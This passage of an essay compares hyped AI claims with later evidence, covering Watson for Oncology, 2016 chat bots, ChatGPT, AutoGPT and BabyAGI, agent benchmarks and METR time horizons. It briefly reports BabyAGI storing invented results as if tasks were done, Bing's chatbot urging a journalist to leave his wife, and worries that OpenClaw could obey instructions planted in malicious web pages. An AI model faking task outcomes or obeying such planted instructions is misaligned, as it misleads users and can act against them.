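MD Anderson shelved its Watson project after spending $62.1 million, according to Goldberg and Ong (2017) in *Audit*. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* puts IBM's share at $39 million and the consultancy PwC's at $23 million. It also quotes the auditors' finding that nobody was using the system in patient care by September 2016. The audit covered purchasing rules, several of which the project had broken, so it provides little evidence about whether the technology could have worked.

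The project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that the software struggled with the abbreviations, errors and differing styles in medical records, which she said was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The bigger obstacle was a lack of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to find the small groups who respond unusually well or badly to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more. IBM replied that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology. That is a fair point about the MD Anderson failure, but finding new treatments with either product would have needed patient data on that scale.

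Hospitals mostly tested Watson for Oncology by measuring *concordance*, which is how often its recommendations for past or current patients matched their own doctors' choices. The rate was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy the software. Elsewhere it was as high as 96% for some cancers. Since the software reproduced the preferences of one New York hospital, these studies mainly measured how closely local practice resembled that hospital's. A doctor who always agrees with the software learns nothing new from it. A concordance study also can't show who was right when the doctor and the software disagree, because that depends on what happens to patients.

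No independent study had tested whether the product helped patients or doctors. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, compared it in an interview with STAT to parachutes, which he said had not been tested in a randomised trial either.

But Watson's benefit, unlike a parachute's, was not obvious. When STAT visited Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the software recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient.

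By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreed to use the product, only two of them American. They paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said it saved time and helped more patients get good care, which is plausible where specialists are scarce. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

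Watson did win the quiz, and it could pass on one hospital's treatment preferences. The capability claim about new approaches to treatment was *not borne out*. Watson was probably modestly useful in hospitals with few specialists and almost useless in some others, though nobody measured this properly. The claim that it would transform cancer care was *not borne out*.

### The messaging bots of 2016

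A messaging bot is a program that exchanges messages with a customer inside a chat app and passes requests to a company's systems. Most bots in 2016 used buttons or matched the customer's words to a short list of tasks, so they could handle only the requests their developers had foreseen.

At Microsoft's Build conference in March 2016, chief executive Satya Nadella said "we are on the cusp of a new frontier" (ITPro, *Build 2016*, 2016). Nadella also declared that "bots are the new apps" (Fortune, 2023). At the same event, Microsoft released a Bot Framework that let developers with little experience build their own bots (Popular Science, *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army Of Bots*). Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots on April 12, with more than 40 partners. After a shopping demonstration, David Marcus, the head of Messenger, told the audience that "you're going to spend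 a lot more money than you think" (Fortune, 2016).

The case for bots was reasonable. People would no longer need to download and update a separate app for every company, because they could reach them all through the chat app they already used (Fortune, 2016). But there had been a warning sign the week before Build, when Microsoft withdrew Tay, a bot that imitated a teenage girl, after it began producing racist abuse within 24 hours of its release (Fortune, 2016).

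Marcus backed away from his claims after five months. Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016) reports that he said in September 2016 that bots had become overhyped "very, very quickly" and that the early ones "weren't good enough to replace traditional apps". Facebook had given developers two weeks to build the first bots.

Two weeks is very little, but more time didn't solve the problem. Early in 2017, Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that Facebook's bots failed on 70% of requests unless a person stepped in. A company with that failure rate still needs most of its customer service staff, and its customers have to repeat themselves. Some of those requests were probably steps in a longer task, where failures compound. If buying a shirt takes three steps and a bot manages each 30% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 3% of purchases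 go through without help. The clothing company Everlane, one of the first Messenger partners, gave up its bot and went back to email. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) found that Facebook was scaling back the AI in its bots, and joked in its headline that the bots had then started to work.

The capability claim, that bots could replace apps with the technology of 2016, was *not borne out*, as Marcus admitted. The usefulness claim was not borne out either, at least for the general-purpose conversation that Microsoft and Facebook advertised. As for impact, people did not swap their apps for bots, but Nadella's broader idea, that ordinary language would become a common way to operate computers, was *right but early* by about seven years.

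In Business Insider's *Even Facebook's Messenger boss thinks chatbots were overhyped*, Marcus, Messenger's head, pointed out that people had also overhyped the web and mobile apps in the short term. That's true, but the web and apps serve as examples because they later succeeded. Someone defending a product that went on to fail could have made the same comparison in 2016, so it didn't help investors tell whether bots would succeed.

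Voice assistants followed a similar course at far greater expense. Amazon had reportedly sold 100 million Alexa devices by 2019. But in a 2025 column quoted in *Criticism of AI hypes*, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the company lost tens of billions of dollars on them and fired thousands of workers. Device sales poorly predicted whether people would use the assistants in ways that made money.

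### How ChatGPT became a sensation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and OpenAI had trained it further on human ratings so that it would follow instructions. ChatGPT could attempt to answer requests that its developers had not foreseen.

On December 3, 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk wrote that it was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off. In March 2023 Bill Gates declared that "the Age of AI has begun" and compared its importance to that of mobile phones and the internet. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study in the *International Journal of Communication* of how the excitement arose, quotes both men.

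Bareis examined three kinds of material from November 2022 to August 2024:

- the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions of ChatGPT's
- statements by 17 well-known technology figures, whom Bareis found by following their references to one another
- 86 *New York Times* articles, selected by hand from 866 search results

Bareis read these for recurring metaphors, stories and cultural references, treated web page design as part of the rhetoric, and grouped the results into four "building blocks". The first is companies' presentation of chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the early version had no access to outside information and often made things up. The second is stories about uncanny behaviour, the best known being a *Times* journalist's transcript in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.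 The third is coverage of the technology companies as rivals in a battle, and the fourth is talk of AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling.

The most surprising finding is that the *Times* used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did, which shifts some of the responsibility from practitioners to journalists. At least some practitioners were trying to tone down the drama. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

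Bareis's account of motives is weaker. Bareis holds that people who hype a technology don't care whether what they say is true, and that the 2023 public warnings about human extinction worked as another way to draw attention. A close reading of public statements can show that a warning attracted attention, but not that the signatories wanted attention more than safety, or that the warning was wrong. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the start, so the study can't be used to find out which claims were exaggerated. The 17 figures are a selection of the loudest, and some, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, are not practitioners.

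The study raises a good question about whether ChatGPT's launch succeeded because of its presentation. Large language models existed before ChatGPT, and Bareis argues that ChatGPT shared their bias and their tendency to make things up. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released three months earlier, flopped. If ChatGPT was only a little better than its predecessors, presentation might explain its reception, in which case people should have lost interest once the novelty wore off.

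### Why people kept using it

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said 800 million people were using it every week. That is much better evidence of usefulness than the 100 million users it drew in its first two months, because curiosity can lead people to try a free website once but is unlikely to keep so many coming back every week.

The other three systems help to explain this.

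| System | What someone needed to try it | What happened with an unforeseen request |
|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR | Access to a shared computer | A stock remark or a return to an earlier subject |
| Watson for Oncology | A hospital contract | No recommendation outside the cancers it covered |
| Bots of 2016 | A chat app | Usually failure, or a member of staff took over |
| ChatGPT | A web browser | An attempt, of varying quality |

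Easy access doesn't explain much by itself, since the bots of 2016 were just as easy to try and Facebook put them in front of an enormous audience. An engaging conversation isn't enough either, because DOCTOR offered one. Neither is publicity, since Watson had a famous name and years of television advertising.

ChatGPT's breadth looks like the most important difference. A person whose first request went badly could try a different kind a minute later and might find one that worked, whereas a customer who couldn't buy a shirt from a shopping bot had no reason to come back. Breadth also meant that OpenAI didn't need to know in advance what the product was for. Users found uses for it themselves, without waiting for a company to connect the software to medical records or a stock-control system.

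The cost of mistakes probably mattered nearly as much. Someone who asks for a draft email reads it before sending it, so a bad draft wastes a few seconds. A bad cancer recommendation could injure a patient, and a doctor who checks each one thoroughly saves little time. ChatGPT could be useful while it was still unreliable because its users did the checking. (Autonomous frameworks such as AutoGPT removed much of that checking in 2023.)

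Another explanation is that people kept using ChatGPT because of its later versions. OpenAI replaced the underlying model many times, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Bareis notes that by early 2025 many chatbots could retrieve current information from the web. The invitation to "ask me anything" described the first version poorly but became more accurate as the product changed. The use recorded in 2025 therefore can't prove that people who praised the original release had judged it correctly. They may have been right mainly about how quickly it would improve.

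All of these explanations fit the four cases, and the systems differ in too many ways to rule any of them out. BlenderBot is the most informative comparison because it used the same general technology as ChatGPT and came out in the same year. Its failure suggests that breadth was not enough either, and that the answers first had to reach some level of quality.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a smaller jump in capability than its reception implied. Developers could already use models from the same series, and much of what changed was that anyone could now talk to one. The claim that ordinary people would find such a system useful was *true on time*.

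### The early predictions about ChatGPT

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, made the clearest prediction about impact. On December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". He argued that AI would eliminate the page of search results, where Google makes most of its money, and that Google couldn't fully deploy AI itself without destroying the most valuable part of its business. TechNews reproduces the post and adds that Google declared an internal "code red" that month. *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) reports Buchheit's clarification that the disruption might not come from ChatGPT itself.

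When the two years ended in December 2024, Google still had a results page, and its annual revenue from search and related services had risen from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $198 billion in 2024. The impact claim was *not borne out*. Part of Buchheit's reasoning was sound, since people did begin asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. But he was wrong that Google was trapped. In May 2024 it began placing AI-written answers above the ordinary results for American users, and its search revenue kept growing in 2025. Revenue is an imperfect measure of disruption, though. Google can earn more from each search while sending fewer visitors to other websites, so publishers may have experienced disruption that Google's accounts don't show.

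Nine days after ChatGPT's release, *The Atlantic* published "The End of High-School English" by Daniel Herman, a teacher. Herman was an outsider to AI, but he knew enough about student essays to judge whether ChatGPT could write them. He was right that it could produce a passable essay, and in 2025 Haigh listed student plagiarism among the technology's main immediate uses. This seriously changed one form of assessment, because essays written at home became much weaker proof of what a student can do, but schools went on teaching English. Bareis also records speculation that language teachers would become obsolete. That prediction was *not borne out* by 2026 if it meant soon, and is *too vague to score* otherwise.

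Predictions about programming jobs tended to have longer deadlines. In mid-2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, said there would be no programmers in five years, a prediction that can't be judged until 2028. Early evidence points in that direction for the youngest developers. Stanford economists found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its late-2022 peak and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain some of that decline, and a decline of this size among the youngest developers is still far from the end of the occupation.

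Haigh wrote in a February 2025 column that, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, few if any companies had demonstrated major cost savings from generative AI, and that its best-proven use was helping programmers write code. By then hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week. Individuals had adopted it quickly, as some people had predicted, but companies and occupations had not changed at the same speed, despite predictions that they would.

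## The autonomous agent frameworks of 2023

In the spring of 2023, developers built *agent frameworks*, software wrapped around a language model to make it act as an agent. They were trying to remove the need for a person to check the model's output, as ChatGPT required.

The two best-known frameworks came out three days apart. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games-technology company in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT online on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, followed with BabyAGI on April 2. A friend of Nakajima's suggested the name, in which AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company.

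### How the loop worked

BabyAGI is the simpler program. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats six steps:

1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Search the stored results of earlier tasks for anything related to it.
3. Send the language model the objective, the related results and the task, and ask for an answer.
4. Store the answer.
5. Ask the model what new tasks follow from the answer, and add them to the list.
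6. Ask the model to put the list in order of priority, then start again.

Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* describes BabyAGI as four cooperating agents, but three of them are different prompts to a language model and the fourth is mostly a database search. The first version also did nothing in the outside world. If the objective was to find customers for a bakery and the top task was to phone ten cafés, the model would write something about phoning them, the program would store that text as the result, and the next round would proceed as if the calls had been made. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

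AutoGPT could act by running commands that GPT-4 chose. Dan Chen of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who spent an afternoon reading the code of several agents, describes the process in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*. The program sends GPT-4 a goal, such as planning a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns, along with a list of permitted commands (such as searching the web, writing a file or running code) and as much of the history as will fit. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with some reasoning and one command. The program runs the command, adds the outcome to the history and sends everything back. It can also call GPT-4 a second time to judge whether the proposed action is good or bad and explain why.

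By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each step. A "continuous mode" let it run without approval, and Latent Space warned that this was very likely to go wrong.

Neither developer trained a model. BabyAGI had 140 lines, 105 of them code, according to its own notes. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines, but Chen still called it "a light prompting layer" running in a loop with memory. GPT-4 also wrote the research-style paper about Nakajima's agent, working from the code, according to a note in Lifeboat Foundation's *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. The frameworks let GPT-4 use tools, store information and run repeatedly, but any skill at planning or recovering from a mistake had to come from GPT-4 itself.

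### The claims of April 2023

That April, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, announced, "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents." It ranked agents alongside AI writing tools, image generators, assistants for knowledge workers and ChatGPT. Richards's original demonstration was an AI that would develop and run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering".

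Journalists went at least as far. Kahn, writing on April 15, told readers that BabyAGI could "create and run a content marketing business", although the same article noted that Nakajima's original version didn't carry out its own answers. (Other developers had by then added that ability.)

Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reports that on April 21, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is a user's bookmark. It reached that number in 22 days and had more stars than the programming language Go. BabyAGI had 12,000. Stars measure interest, not use, so they are a poor sign of whether a program works.

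Several practitioners were more careful. Sequoia Capital wrote that it was unclear how useful agents were for real tasks, and that they might be a lasting shift or just one more step among many. Chen called a working agent with unrestricted access to the internet "an open research problem" that needed much better models. The AI researcher Jim Fan regarded AutoGPT as a "fun experiment" and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were cherry-picked. Nathan Benaich, an investor, told Kahn that the important question was how robust agents would be once the public gave them unusual tasks.

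Latent Space announced in its headline that the killer app had arrived, but the essay's forecast was more cautious. It compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015, predicted that people would hand over control in stages during the next decade, and said reliable planning would probably need further advances in the underlying models. The essay's accuracy therefore depends on whether the headline or the timetable is graded.

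### Loops, invented files and bills

Users soon ran into the same few problems. Agents got stuck repeating a task, and Sequoia Capital thought this was because they struggled to know when to "take a step back". Chen describes an agent that tried to open a tweet but got an error because it wasn't logged in. It didn't recognize that logging in might change the response. The party-planning agent tried to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which didn't exist.

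Agents also lost track of what they were doing. GPT-4's standard version could take in about 8,000 tokens at once (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word), including the instructions and the history, so the earliest steps of a long job no longer fit. The frameworks could store old results in a database, but that helped only if the search retrieved the right ones. If the record of an earlier attempt was missing from its input, an agent was liable to try the same thing again.

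OpenAI charged at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens sent to GPT-4, so each repeated step that sent 6,000 tokens cost at least 18 cents, not counting the charge for the reply. An agent that repeated that step 200 times overnight would cost its owner at least $36 and produce nothing. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk.

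### Why small error rates ruin long tasks

These anecdotes don't show how often agents failed, but the arithmetic that applied to a three-step purchase from a bot in 2016 suggests they would fail often. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
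|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time would barely notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability, but an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step can manage tasks ten times as long as one that is 99% reliable. This is probably much of why GPT-4 seemed capable in conversation but unreliable when run in a loop. It also means that steady gains in reliability can make agents look as if they suddenly started working.

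The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, though, some of which make success more likely and others less. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four errors out of five, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. But an error can also lead to more errors, because the wrong result stays in the history and the model builds on it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answer immediately. Qwen3, when allowed to reason before answering, stayed relatively stable even at the hundredth turn.

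Prompting a model to reconsider its answers does not always fix mistakes, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that it can also spoil correct answers. AutoGPT's self-criticism had this weakness because the second call asked the same model for an opinion without giving it new evidence. Running a program and reading the error message does supply new evidence, but the agent has to know how to use it.

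### Two tests from 2023

Researchers published two good tests of such systems that year. The first, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), has 812 tasks built around working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a shop's management system. One task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums in a copy of Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a particular project. Scoring depends mostly on the outcome, such as whether the file contains the right route, so an agent gets no credit for a plausible plan.

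The best agent using GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried a sample of 170 and completed 78.24% of them, taking an average of 110 seconds per task.

Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks when its instructions invited it to stop if a task was impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. The agent was also inconsistent. It completed every version in only four of 61 groups of near-identical tasks, so a user who had watched it succeed once still couldn't rely on it for the next, very similar job.

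WebArena tested GPT-4 in a loop that the researchers wrote themselves. The second test, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), included AutoGPT. It has 466 questions that are tedious for people but conceptually simple, each with one short answer. A typical easy question is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to an American government website. Level 1 questions mostly need no more than five steps, Level 2 questions between five and ten, and Level 3 questions can need any number.

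| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| AutoGPT using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person selected | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

Weighting each level's score by its number of questions gives AutoGPT about 22 correct answers out of 466 and GPT-4 about 20. The framework therefore added almost nothing overall, and on Level 1 it was slower than a person. GPT-4 with hand-picked tools got about 68, so tools clearly helped, but much of the benefit disappeared when AutoGPT had to choose them itself.

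AutoGPT's score fell from 14.4% on Level 1 to 0.4% on Level 2, or one question in 245. If Level 2 questions needed twice as many equally hard steps, the simple formula would give about 2% (0.144 squared). Combining different tools was probably harder than using one tool for longer.

Mialon and colleagues thought AutoGPT's disappointing result might partly reflect the way it called GPT-4, and wanted a new evaluation. Bias against the framework is unlikely to explain the result, since one co-author worked at AutoGPT. The better-scoring version used tools that changed often and that a person chose for each question, so its 68 is closer to an upper estimate than to what an ordinary user would have got.

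### Devin, a specialised agent

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent designed for one occupation, as the first AI software engineer. The research company Answer.AI tried it for a month and reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) that it failed 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at 3, with the other 3 inconclusive. Devin at first connected outside services and built working applications, but then struggled with tasks that looked easier. The testers minded the time they lost trying to rescue failing tasks more than the failures themselves.

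With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to 35%. But a second trial also found a low success rate. In December 2024, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave Devin ten varied tasks. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, at a cost of $212.

The same engineer changed course four months later. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), Liquid AI has kept its subscription, and the engineer credits learning how to use the tool: expect Devin to do 30–50% of the work, and split a large job into small pieces that are easy to test. This fits the arithmetic. At 95% a step, an agent finishes 20 steps 36% of the time but finishes any given 5 steps 77% of the time, and a person who checks each piece can stop an error from spreading. The agent had become useful to this engineer after the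 engineer stopped treating it as autonomous. (Whether such tools make developers faster overall is a separate question, which needs controlled experiments.)

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

Benchmarks with different tasks are hard to compare across years, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measured task length by how long skilled people took and fitted a curve relating it to an agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

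| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Going from 5 minutes to 40 hours takes nearly nine doublings, or about one every five months over roughly three and a half years. Faisal gives a recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

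A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes on that work but still failed most of WebArena's two-minute tasks, so a horizon measured in one field shouldn't be applied to another.

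The individual estimates are imprecise. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few very long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. GPT-4's five-minute horizon falls in that range, so a small difference in ability could have changed its figure a lot, and some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looks. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried different ways of treating the human times and found that individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

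Time horizons also allow a rough check on compounding error. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, so under this model its 80% horizon should be about 18 minutes. METR's figure is about 20, so the model fits quite well in this case.

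It does less well on individual tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. If failures were mostly bad luck, nearly every task would have a mixture of successes and failures. Long tasks probably fail partly because they are more likely to contain something the agent can't do, no matter how many times it tries.

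### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Developers in 2023 tried to improve agents by writing better prompts around a finished model. Later improvement came largely from changing the model itself, particularly through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward. A developer gives the model a problem whose solution a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. If the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass, the training adjusts it so that the choices it made in those three become more likely. After many rounds, habits that tend to lead to a passing result, such as running the code before finishing, become common even if nobody wrote them into a prompt.

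In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new stage in training language models. He wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", including breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

The idea was not new, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives several reasons why it hadn't worked earlier. Models from before about 2024 seem to have been too weak to benefit, the methods have since become more stable, and mathematics and code give an unambiguous reward. The first reason makes sense, because a model that fails all of its sixteen attempts at a problem provides nothing to reinforce. If it's right, the builders of AutoGPT couldn't have had a reliable agent in 2023 even with a much larger training budget.

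*A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* describes Cognition's test of Devin with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in this way, in place of the older GPT-4o. Cognition reported that the new model often backtracked and considered alternatives, and that Devin more often found the root cause of a fault instead of treating the symptom. Cognition sells Devin, so this is not independent evidence. But Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view from their own tests. They attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at logical reasoning and tool use. In terms of the formula, the new models made fewer errors per step and corrected more of them.

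Models could also process more of a task at once. The context limit for Meta's Llama models rose from 8,192 tokens to about 128,000 between two versions (Probably Dance, *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, 2026). Models also learned to write short programs for calculations instead of guessing the answers, and to search the web for facts they lacked.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested newer models on GAIA's 165 public questions. The best combination of model and framework, which used Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one framework and 49.7% in another, so the choice of framework hardly mattered for that model. It may have mattered a great deal for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 37.0% in one and 64.2% in the other, but the second run also used a setting that allowed more reasoning. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model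 like o1, but it did far better than GPT-4 had with hand-picked tools, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The questions and their answers had been public since 2023, so some of the gain could come from models having seen them in training.

### Agents in 2026 and the reception of OpenClaw

By November 2026 METR's original tests had become too easy, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave new estimates from a harder set. The set includes longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) links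 these weak results to the training method, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

By early 2026 another free agent program, OpenClaw (first called Clawdbot), had gone through a burst of fame much like AutoGPT's. It runs on the user's own computer and can connect to messages, calendars and files. It gained over 80,000 GitHub stars in days, according to *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, and people bought small computers just to run it. In one widely repeated story, a user asked it to book a restaurant, and when the online service had no table, the agent found and installed voice software, phoned the restaurant and got one.

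That is the kind of recovery AutoGPT couldn't make when a website refused it access. But it is a single story, and people told impressive stories about AutoGPT too. The complaints are perhaps more informative. Users in 2023 mostly complained that agents made no progress, while OpenClaw's users complained that agents did too much. These users worried that an agent with full access to a personal computer could follow instructions in a malicious web page or message. Both groups also complained about large bills.

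*From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* concludes that agents were once too weak to be useful and are now too powerful to be safe. Its author sells managed agents to academic publishers and benefits if readers distrust unmanaged ones, and the article reports no measurement of how often OpenClaw finishes a job. The evidence that agents now work comes from tests such as METR's. OpenClaw's popularity adds little evidence, because AutoGPT was just as popular and didn't work.

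### Was AutoGPT right but early?

The first reason for this verdict is that the design survived. Current agents still put a language model in a loop with a goal, a set of tools and a record of earlier steps. AutoGPT used a modified form of a loop named ReAct, and ReAct is still among the frameworks METR uses to run its tests. Coding agents did become a major application of language models. If "here" in April 2023 meant that people could already hand over multi-step work, the claim was about two years early, since it became true for self-contained software tasks at some point in 2025. The slower timetable in the same essay has so far been too cautious, at least for software.

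However, the excitement was about particular programs. People could already predict that AI agents would work one day, but AutoGPT's admirers claimed that running GPT-4 in a loop was enough. GAIA showed that it wasn't. The missing capability came from training that neither framework included. AutoGPT had the right basic design, but the training was the hard part, so it seems wrong to credit AutoGPT with the agents of 2025.

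The boldest claim came from Richards's demonstration of an agent meant to build businesses and make its owner richer. Success at that takes a long time to confirm and depends heavily on judgement, which was still the weakest area for agents in November 2026. Completing a week of well-specified programming does not show that an agent can decide which company to start.

The claims that AutoGPT and BabyAGI were capable and useful as released were *not borne out*, and both releases were false alarms. The broader claim that autonomous agents would become a leading use of language models was *right but early*, by roughly two years. The claim about self-running businesses is *too vague to score* because it had no date. Chen and the others who wrote in spring 2023 that agents would have to wait for better models were right, and they had the same code and demonstrations as everyone else.

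## Claims made for the models of 2026, tested on real work

By early 2026 developers had much better models than the one AutoGPT had used, and practitioners were again describing AI that could work alone for hours. Shumer's February essay became the best-known example. It is easier to check than most because he described a working day in some detail and gave dates for several predictions.

### Shumer's working day

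Shumer said that people in the industry were reporting what had already happened in their own jobs, "not making predictions". He would describe an app in a few sentences and leave the AI to work out the layout and design. The AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and changed whatever didn't look or feel right. When Shumer then tested the app, he found it "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding the AI and editing its work.

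Most of this is believable. An agent that runs its own program gets new evidence about its mistakes, and AutoGPT's self-criticism never supplied such evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Shumer recommended, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. In January, Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra later reached about 40 hours, near the top of the range she had considered plausible.

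"Usually perfect" is a much stronger claim. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Shumer had offered no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. He added that a longer version of the essay cited METR's time horizons without explaining that they describe tasks on which the AI fails half the time. That criticism was fair, because Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon is good evidence both that it could often finish a large piece of software and that it often failed to.

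Shumer also picked an easy kind of task. He let the AI choose the design, and he alone decided whether the result was good enough, so the app didn't have to meet a detailed specification. A bank that needs a payments program to agree with twenty years of existing records could reject it for many reasons that would never come up in Shumer's test. Even if his account of that Monday is accurate, it could still be a poor guide to most programmers' jobs.

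Chilson and Frazier accepted the capability claim but thought Shumer contradicted himself by complaining that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future, then showing that anyone could build an app by asking for one. The two points are compatible, because a few companies can decide what a tool is able to do while millions of people decide what to use it for. Their reply also makes its own transformation claim, that AI could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time", which is *too vague to score*. They support it with success stories, such as a journalist who saves ten hours by using ChatGPT to format newsletters and edit videos. Like the case histories in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, these stories show that AI can help someone, but not how often it does.

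### Reflection 70B

Shumer's own record was another reason for caution. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, calling it the world's best open model (one that anyone can download and run). He and Sahil Chaudhary, of the start-up Glaive, had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to look for mistakes in its own reasoning before answering. The scores Shumer published matched or beat those of leading commercial models on several benchmarks.

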